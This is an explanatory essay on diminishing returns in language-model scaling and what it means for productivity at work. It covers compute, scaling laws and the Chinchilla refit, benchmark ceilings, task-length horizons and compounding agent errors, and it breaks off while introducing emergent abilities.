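# Will diminishing returns slow progress in large language models and the productivity gains they bring to work?

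## What does it mean to say that AI has diminishing returns?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that learns from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. It can then answer questions, write software or draft a report. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text, which takes far more computing power each time.

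The idea of diminishing returns comes from economics. When a farmer fertilises a field, the second sack adds less to the harvest than the first, and the third adds less again. The economist Scott Sumner applied the idea to language models in *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, a November 2024 blog post on Econlib. He wrote that someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks knows quite a bit of economics, and he doubted that a hundred more would even double that knowledge.

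"AI has diminishing returns" can mean that each extra unit of computing power improves a model less than the one before, that models are improving less from year to year, or that new models fall short of what researchers had predicted. Any one of these can be true while the others are false. It also matters what one measures, because there are many steps between a developer's spending on chips and economic output.

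### From money to output

Developers first turn money into computing power, or compute, by buying or renting specialised chips and paying for the electricity to run them. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the number of these operations used to train it. For the largest models, that number has probably passed 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

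The amount of useful computation a dollar buys changes from year to year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) separates "logical compute", the quantity that matters for a model's performance, from the physical resources that deliver it. On this view, diminishing returns mean that developers need more and more chips, power and money, which they can sustain only if hardware, algorithms and systems keep getting more efficient. The amount of computation a dollar buys can therefore rise even while returns at later steps get worse.

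More compute improves a model's predictions of text. In pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most compute, a model predicts the next piece of text in an immense number of examples and adjusts its internal numbers when a prediction is off. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, so lower is better. Some of the loss is irreducible, because no amount of training makes ordinary text perfectly predictable. Researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the loss to the size of the model, the quantity of data and the compute. Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, can also reach the same performance with less compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that this progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of between two and six each year.

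Developers also use compute after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as maths or programming problems, and the training process rewards good results. The finished model then uses inference compute every time it answers or acts. Many current models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they reply, which takes more inference compute and gives better answers to hard problems. A developer with another hundred million dollars can therefore spend it on pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference, and there is no particular reason to expect returns to fall at the same rate in each.

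People want a lower loss because they want models that can do more, which they usually measure with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, in which scores barely move while the test is much too hard, then climb, then flatten out near 100%. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks leave little room for improvement within one to three years. The flat top of the curve looks like diminishing returns, but it may only mean that the test has become too easy.

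To get around this, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models score higher for doing well on harder tests. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scores 150.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, uses a measure that is easier to picture. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person), or that it could take over any two hours of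 somebody's job. The tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear criteria for success, and most jobs are messier. The estimates are also rough: in January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was put at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty (METR, 2026).

The same progress can look steady on the ECI and accelerating when measured by time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. If four models each scored five points higher than the last, their ECI scores would rise in equal steps, while their time horizons might go from one hour to two, four and then eight.

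There is less evidence about gains at work than about gains on tests, but one experiment covers almost every step from training compute to productivity. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers realistic tasks from their professions, and randomly assigned each person to one of thirteen language models or to no model. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6.3% less time on a task. Each year of model progress, which includes better algorithms as well as more compute, was associated with about 8% less. An 8% reduction saves two minutes on a task that took people around 25 minutes unaided.

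Two minutes saved add to output only if the worker does something useful with them and the next person in line is ready for the result. Economists track this with two measures, defined in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity compares output with all the measured inputs together, chiefly labour and capital. The difference matters for AI because it is unusually expensive. If an insurer doubles its spending on servers and its staff process more claims per hour, labour productivity rises, but total factor productivity rises only if output grows faster than the combined inputs.

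In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) calculates the economy-wide productivity gain as roughly the share of tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average saving on those tasks. If AI affects a fifth of all tasks, weighted by their cost, and makes them a tenth cheaper, the gain is 2%. A model that doubles the saving raises the gain to 4%, and so does a model that is no better at the old tasks but can do twice as many kinds of task.

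### Returns can fall at one link and rise at another

Diminishing returns at one link in the chain from compute to revenue don't necessarily mean diminishing returns overall. Suppose a model's score rises with the square root of compute, so that four times the compute only doubles the score. Suppose also that customers will pay in proportion to the cube of the score, because a model that is twice as good can do jobs the older one could not. Then four times the compute brings in eight times the revenue, so compute has increasing returns in revenue even though it has diminishing returns in score.

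The numbers are invented, but the possibility is serious. The philosopher Toby Ord raises it in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay that is otherwise harshly critical of how poorly language models scale. He notes that if financial returns grew faster than the resources that go in, we would expect a small number of companies to each invest as much as they could, which is a fair description of the industry.

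Scaling up a model can also improve it as expected without bringing a proportionate economic return. Bengio and colleagues see a sign of this in OpenAI's withdrawal of its large model GPT-4.5, whose technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. Merali similarly found that the quality of models' work rose with training compute when they did tasks by themselves. People who used a model did better work than people without one, but the quality hardly differed between older and newer models. Merali's explanation is that users stop once the work is good enough. If that is right, more compute was still producing better models, and the people in the experiment weren't using the improvement to do better work, although they did keep finishing faster.

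### Three claims under one phrase

Strictly, diminishing marginal returns means that each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before. This definition doesn't involve time, whereas a slowdown is a fall in the rate of improvement per year. People easily confuse the two, and an example shows why they shouldn't. Suppose a score with no upper limit rises by ten points whenever compute grows tenfold, and developers increase compute tenfold every year.

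| Year | Compute (units) | Score | Gain over the year | Gain per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | – | – |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 70 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 80 | 10 | 0.011 |

By the third year, the marginal return on a unit of compute is a hundredth of what it was in the first, but progress per year is the same because a hundred times as much compute is used.

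Now suppose money runs short in year 4, so compute only triples. The score rises by 4.8 points instead of 10. Progress slows because compute grew less, even though the relation between compute and score is exactly the same as before.

The real figures have roughly followed this pattern. According to Forethought's essay, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3, and each model was plainly better than the last. The essay also cites Epoch AI's estimates from early 2025 that compute was growing fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Combined, that is twelve times more effective compute each year, close to the tenfold in the table. Ord seems right that progress looks impressive when measured against time and unimpressive when measured against resources.

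The table rests on the assumption that every tenfold increase adds the same ten points. In an older projection from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the gains shrink. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%, but the projection was only about 80% for a billion dollars and 90% for a trillion. The gain from each tenfold increase falls from ten points to five and then to little more than three, so even a budget that grew tenfold every year would bring slower and slower progress on that test. Part of this slowdown comes from the ceiling at 100%. By the time CSET described the projection, record pass rates were already above those numbers, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models.

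Finally, "diminishing returns" can mean that results have fallen short of what the scaling laws predict. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the phrase should mean this, both in his replies to Sumner under the Econlib post and in a short note, *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*. In the replies, he pointed out that developers had measured the diminishing returns in detail and used them to plan their models, so telling an AI researcher that data has diminishing returns was not news. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote.

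In the table's terms, a shortfall would be a model with 10,000 units of compute that scores 84 instead of the 90 the pattern predicts. Unlike the last column of the table, that result would be a surprise. A shortfall can also happen without a slowdown. If a developer increased compute a hundredfold in a single year and reached 92 instead of the predicted 100, there would be a shortfall even though the year's gain was the largest so far.

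The exchange followed press reports in late 2024 that new models at several companies had disappointed. Gwern's main complaint was that outsiders couldn't tell in what way the models had fallen short, and he considered several possibilities. The training runs might have broken down, or they might have gone normally but produced models that predicted text less well than they should have. The new models might have had too little extra compute, since the leaps between GPT generations had come from increases of around a hundredfold, and a tenfold increase should bring only a modest gain. Or the models might predict text as well as planned but do no better on benchmarks, or do better on benchmarks without impressing users. Each of these problems has a different cause and a different remedy. For example, building more data centres would fix a shortage of compute, but it would not restore the earlier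 rate of improvement if the scaling curve had bent permanently.

Forecasters have to distinguish between these possibilities because extrapolating from past yearly progress also assumes that the inputs will keep growing. Bengio and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Diminishing returns from larger training runs are one possible cause of a stall. For investors, the risk is partly circular. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a leading training run at about $500 million, and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If revenue does not follow, companies may cut spending, which would slow the growth of compute and could slow progress even if every scaling law still holds. Governments face widely differing estimates of AI's economic effects. The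 working-paper version of Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the gain in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Merali, who uses Acemoglu's framework but lets the models keep improving, estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over a decade. A finance ministry that planned for one of those figures and got the other would badly misjudge tax revenue, and probably retraining needs as well.

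## What do scaling laws predict for each extra unit of compute?

The step from training compute to loss has the most precise formulas of any step between a developer's spending and economic output. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, while a loss of 1 would mean about 37%.

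### Two sets of experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The loss followed a power law for each of model size, data and compute, so each doubling of compute, for example, multiplied the loss by the same factor. Changing the models' shape, such as by stacking more and thinner layers, hardly affected the loss. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%. When compute was used in the best way, the loss fell in proportion to C^−0.050, where C is compute, so doubling compute cut the loss by a little over 3%. The team noted that such a power law means diminishing returns, which supports Gwern's point that developers knew about them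 from the start.

The same work recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers took this advice seriously, and over the next two years the largest models grew much faster than their training data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. They traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, looked for the best model size at each of nine fixed compute budgets, and fitted a formula to all the final losses. All three methods suggested that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten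 times the compute, a model should have roughly three times as many parameters and train on roughly three times as much text.

They then tested the advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as an existing one, Gopher. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher.

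Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- E is the irreducible loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^α is the loss that comes from the model being too small.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the loss that comes from training on too little text.
- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks.

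The original constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and the formula didn't fit them. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original team's lead authors explained that the fitting program had stopped too early. The refit is

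L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The old constants implied that the best model would be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

The refit formula gives Gopher a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, compared with 0.081 and 0.075 for Chinchilla. Gopher's developers used compute to make the model larger when most of its remaining loss came from a lack of data. By this formula, a model that balanced size and data could have matched Gopher with roughly half the compute.

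### Halving the reducible loss

Only the last two terms can shrink, and together they make up the reducible loss. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with 100 times the compute can make both the model and the dataset ten times larger. The size term then falls by a factor of 10^0.3478, or 2.2, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.3658, or 2.3. Halving the reducible loss therefore takes somewhat less than 100 times the compute.

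The exact figure follows from choosing the best split. At the optimum, moving a little compute from size to data gains nothing, which is the case when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. The two terms then shrink in step, with N growing as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting either one back into its own term gives the result that Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, state:

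reducible loss ∝ C^−γ, where γ = αβ/(α+β) ≈ 0.178

Halving the reducible loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.178), or about 49, times as much compute. Given the refit's standard errors, the multiple could be anywhere from about 40 to 60, and with the original constants it is 87. The table starts from the Chinchilla model and keeps model size and training data in balance.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in loss from the last tenfold | Fall per added unit of compute |
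|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 | – | – |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 | 0.053 | 0.0059 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 | 0.035 | 0.00039 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 | 0.023 | 0.000026 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. The return on one more unit of compute falls faster, by a factor of 15 for every tenfold increase. This decline is steeper than in the previous section's invented example, where each tenfold increase added the same ten points. If compute grew tenfold every year, the yearly fall in loss would keep shrinking in absolute terms but stay the same as a proportion of the remaining reducible loss. Whether users would notice the shrinking absolute gains or the constant proportional ones depends on how loss translates into ability.

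A 49-fold increase in effective compute takes about a year and a half at the twelvefold yearly growth cited earlier, or nearly three years if it comes only from physical compute, which grows fourfold a year. Both figures hold only if developers can find enough good text to keep the data growing with the model.

Developers also depart from the optimal split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run, which matters to a company with millions of users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that tracks models whose parameters anyone can download, recent ones were trained on about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio recommends. By the refitted formula, using that much data per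 parameter with Chinchilla's budget makes the model about 4.5 times smaller and raises its reducible loss by 15%. Undoing the increase would take a little over twice the compute, which is significant but small next to the factor of 49.

The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws. On one full set of training runs, it roughly halves the prediction error within the fitted range, but it does only slightly better on the most distant extrapolations, the ones that matter for forecasting.

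### Where the figure of a million comes from

The prediction from Kaplan's exponent is far more discouraging. If the whole loss falls as C^−0.050, where C is compute, halving it takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought centres on this result. He reads it off the original chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. He then defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that compute must grow with the 20th power of accuracy.

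Most of the gap between 49 and a million comes from the irreducible loss. Kaplan's formula doesn't have that term, so it treats the whole loss as removable with compute. If a model has a total loss of 3 and an irreducible loss of 1.82, only 1.18 is reducible, so a 1% fall in the reducible part lowers the total by 0.4%. An exponent of 0.178 on the reducible loss then looks like an exponent of about 0.07 on the total.

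Pearce and Song checked this by simulation. They generated training runs from the Chinchilla formula, but only for models as small as those Kaplan's team had used. They then left the same parameters out of their count as Kaplan's team had, and fitted a curve with no floor. This gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. Kaplan's team had reported 0.057 before adjusting for how many examples their models processed at a time, and 0.050 after. The agreement is rough, but it suggests that the two teams mostly observed the same curve and described it differently.

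The counting problem concerns embeddings, the parameters that represent each token in the vocabulary. They make up a large share of a tiny model and very little of a huge one, so leaving them out distorts the trend at small scale. Hoffmann's team had attributed their disagreement with Kaplan over model size mainly to the schedule for shrinking the adjustments made during training. When Pearce and Song trained five very small models, changing that schedule made little difference, but excluding embeddings from the parameter count raised the exponent for the best model size from 0.49 to 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

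Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curve would eventually have to level off at some floor. They suggested that a model's distance from that floor might be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small reduction in this distance could mean a large improvement in quality.

Ord reads the chart correctly, but in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization that runs a podcast, he said that halving the error "that's remaining" takes a million times the compute. That figure is wrong whether he meant the reducible loss or the total loss. Under the refitted law, halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. If he meant the total, Chinchilla's loss would have to fall from 1.97 to 0.99, which is far below the floor of 1.82, so no amount of compute would be enough.

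Ord also argues that the Chinchilla results make matters worse. On a chart with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and the line for the best Chinchilla runs bends, which he takes to mean that returns fall even faster than a power law. But a power law plus a constant bends in just this way as the loss approaches the constant. The bend alone therefore isn't evidence that the reducible part has begun to shrink more slowly. (There may be some real curvature as well: Hoffmann's team noticed signs of it in their largest runs and warned that they might still be overestimating the best model size.)

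Ord's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. With the refit, compute has to grow as roughly the 5.6th power of the improvement in reducible loss. He remarks that computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable. He also explains persuasively why AI companies found such a law exciting anyway. Training runs in 2020 were cheap enough that companies could afford to make them thousands of times larger, and the possible rewards were enormous.

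### A score that runs out of room

Two more recent arguments start from the Chinchilla law and conclude that a plateau is near. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a newer version of the MMLU exam, instead of loss. It draws an S-shaped curve through the scores of two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, with a ceiling near 95%. The curve reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, and in its upper part a tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Shukla concludes that scale alone will not produce artificial general intelligence.

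Near the top of an exam, steady progress can add only one or two points at a time. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer. Starting from 50%, the score rises to 75%, 90%, 96.4% and 98.8%. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15, 6.4 and 2.4, even though the models improve at the same rate throughout.

Shukla's numbers fit this reading. He finds that the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is smaller than the previous one by a factor of about 3.6. On the upper part of an S-curve, that happens when the remaining distance to the ceiling also shrinks by a factor of 3.6 each time. In the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by a factor of only 1.5. So the fitted curve approaches its ceiling much faster than the loss approaches its floor, and the final gains are small almost entirely because so few points are left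 to gain.

The fit also uses only two models, too few to determine the midpoint, steepness and ceiling of an S-curve, so Shukla had to assume the rest. He tried other curves and got similar results, but the ones he names must also level off, whatever the data. The exponent of 0.34 that he uses for compute is Hoffmann's exponent for the number of parameters, and the one for compute is about half as large. The result is better evidence that scores on MMLU-Pro have little room left to rise than that language models have little room left to improve.

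### Will low-budget models catch up?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leading developer, whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on every model. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. The paper uses the original Chinchilla constants, so the reducible loss is 1070 × C^−0.155.

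The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. The gap in loss widens at first, then narrows because the leader soon has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek developer can still reduce its loss quickly. With the paper's numbers, the gap is 0.12 after one year, peaks at 0.20 after a little over three, and falls to 0.09 after ten. With Kaplan's exponent, it peaks after about ten years.

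The arithmetic is right, but the two developers converge in absolute loss. After ten years in this model, the meek developer's reducible loss is 0.102, about seven times the leader's 0.014, and that ratio keeps growing by more than a fifth each year. If small distances from the loss floor matter as much as Kaplan's team suspected, the leader might be pulling further ahead the whole time. The lag in years also grows, since the meek developer takes until nearly year six to reach the loss that the leader reaches in year three.

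Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think that absolute differences in loss are what matter. One is that an ideal observer, who knows the probabilities each model assigns, needs more text to tell which model is better as the gap narrows. With a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 30 after ten years, which is still only a sentence or two. A real reader would need much more, as the paper acknowledges, but it is hard to say how much.

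In the paper's model, the turning point is when the leader's advantage starts to narrow. A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026) goes further than the model supports by describing it as the moment when extra spending stops delivering meaningful gains. The paper restricts its claim to language models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether it holds for reinforcement learning or for training on model-generated text, both of which can teach a language model things not in the original data.

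The closest real comparison is between open-weight models and the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months on average, or about 7 points on its capability index. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and 8 points for the period from January. The uncertainty for a single model is about ten points wide, so the change means little, but there is no sign of the gap closing. For cyber capabilities, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a British government institute's estimate of four to seven months in August, and Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October.

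This is an imperfect test of the theory because the companies behind open-weight models don't have small, fixed budgets. By Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, nearly 60,000 times what $1,000 buys in the paper. Even if the theory is right, a developer with a truly fixed budget should trail the leaders by a growing number of months. A steady lag of a few months therefore probably means that these companies are raising their spending too, or learning from the leaders.

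The evidence fits the part of the argument about shared progress better. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, two points below GPT-5 from the previous August, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute (the figure for GPT-5 is speculative). The paper also predicts that people who only want to run a model, not train one, will catch up faster, because running costs fall so quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best available performance within a year or less, though the best models had also improved by then.

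## Can a small fall in error bring a large gain in ability?

The loss averages prediction error over all tokens, so the word "the" counts as much as the digit that makes a sum correct. A model can therefore improve a lot at one task while its loss hardly changes, or lower its loss without getting better at anything people want from it.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as the loss fell. Only 18 tasks improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, or followed no clear trend. On one question-answering task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed the ranking of two training datasets. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the experiments themselves, since one test that showed no trend among models with similar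 loss did show one over a wider range of losses.

Loss is still informative. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when they differ in size and design. A lower loss therefore usually means a better model, but researchers have to test the model to find out what it is better at.

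### How errors add up over a long task

In the previous section's invented exam, the last tenfold increase in compute raised the score by only 2.4 points, from 96.4% to 98.8%, but it removed two-thirds of the wrong answers. If the questions were steps in one long job, the model could now get about three times as far before making a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model then completes two steps with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. To find the task length at which it succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

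H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the model has an even chance of completing the task, s is 0.5. A model that is right on 99% of steps can then complete a task of −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9% it can complete about 693 steps, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in accuracy makes the task ten times longer. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles it. The length falls if the model must succeed more often. For an 80% chance of success, the model with 99% accuracy can complete only about 22 steps.

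Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests understate the value of further scaling, because a model's economic value may depend on how long a task it can finish. This is a good argument against judging progress by exam scores, but it doesn't remove diminishing returns to compute. Suppose the error rate per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute. A model that can complete 69 steps would complete 104 with ten times the compute and 157 with a hundred times. If the original compute is one unit, the first nine extra units add 35 steps, and the next ninety add only 53. Each extra unit would add more than the last only if a tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate by more than a factor of ten.

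With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, task length in this example would grow by about 56% a year for as long as that growth lasted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the time-horizon measure, found a much faster pace, with horizons doubling about every seven months. Either errors on each step fell faster than the loss, or the models improved in some way that the formula leaves out.

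### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues also asked whether models fail at long tasks because they can't work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They gave each model a dictionary that paired a hundred common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the dictionary supplied the knowledge and the named word the plan, the model only had to carry out the steps.

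The team first tested seven open-weight models with between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69, so its accuracy must have been lower on later turns. Larger models lasted much longer. The gains from size did not seem to shrink, although the team tested at most four sizes from each family and did not try to fit a scaling law.

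Two possible reasons for the decline were the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, the team rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when every earlier answer was right, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a string of errors makes another error likely.

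Making the models larger solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but less accurate after a history of errors. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate on turn 100 when all the previous answers were wrong as when they were right. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards the right answer instead of the likely one, or because the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started each turn afresh. Telling models to check their earlier work was less effective because some ran out of space for text and others made new mistakes while checking.

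The team then gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up with at least 80% success. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula held exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been right on 99.81% of steps and GPT-5 on 99.99%. The two would score almost the same on a test of single additions, although GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times longer.

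Adding up numbers is very different from most work. A real project may have several right ways to proceed, and a person can often correct a mistake, but the experiment gave no credit for corrections.

### What happens after a mistake

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied the same idea to agents, models that work through a task by taking actions such as editing files and running programs. He measured a task's length by the minutes a person would need instead of the number of steps. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks.

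Under the half-life model, tasks must be about a third as long as the 50% horizon for an agent to succeed 80% of the time, and about a seventieth as long for 99%. METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but the measured figure was 15. Across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts the 80% horizon at between a quarter and a sixth of the 50% horizon, so agents fail at short tasks more often than the half-life model implies.

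In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis, which gives the probability of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale. This is the half-life model when k is 1, but if k is lower, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

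This makes a large difference to work that must be reliable. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of nearly nine minutes. With a k of 0.6, it is about half a minute. METR's curve fits the data about as well, and according to Ord its 99% horizon is twenty times longer than the new curve's. He concludes that nobody really knows the 99% horizons, which much useful work depends on.

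Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that agents become more reliable as they work through a task, even when the failure rate appears to fall. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. As tasks get longer, average success drops quickly at first because of the risky ones, then more slowly once the agent is failing at nearly all of those. The failure rate appears to fall, even though it is constant within every task.

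Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The 24-step chains were the first halves of the 48-step chains. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed a larger drop. Using a p measured on a short task in the formula can therefore overestimate how far a model will get on a long one.

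Agents' mistakes on more realistic tasks are not independent either. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

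But agents still succeeded in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, whereas the formula assumes that any mistake ruins the task. The software agents recovered 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed mistakes they usually hadn't noticed on their own. The terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but recovered only 19% of the time, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback.

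The formula can be roughly extended to include repair, if we ignore the way mistakes cluster. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, then (1 − p) × (1 − r) of its steps contain a mistake that stays unrepaired. An agent with 99% accuracy then manages 69 steps with no repairs, 85 if it repairs 19% of its mistakes, and about 247 if it repairs 72%. Better repair can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent completes even if p stays the same. There is some evidence that this has happened. When METR staff read failed runs, they found newer models much better at adapting after a mistake than an older version of GPT-4, which was more likely to repeat the action that had failed.

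### Why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly

An earlier dispute also concerned the arithmetic of compounding errors. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short sums until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then improved sharply. If abilities really appear this suddenly, developers can't forecast them by testing smaller models.

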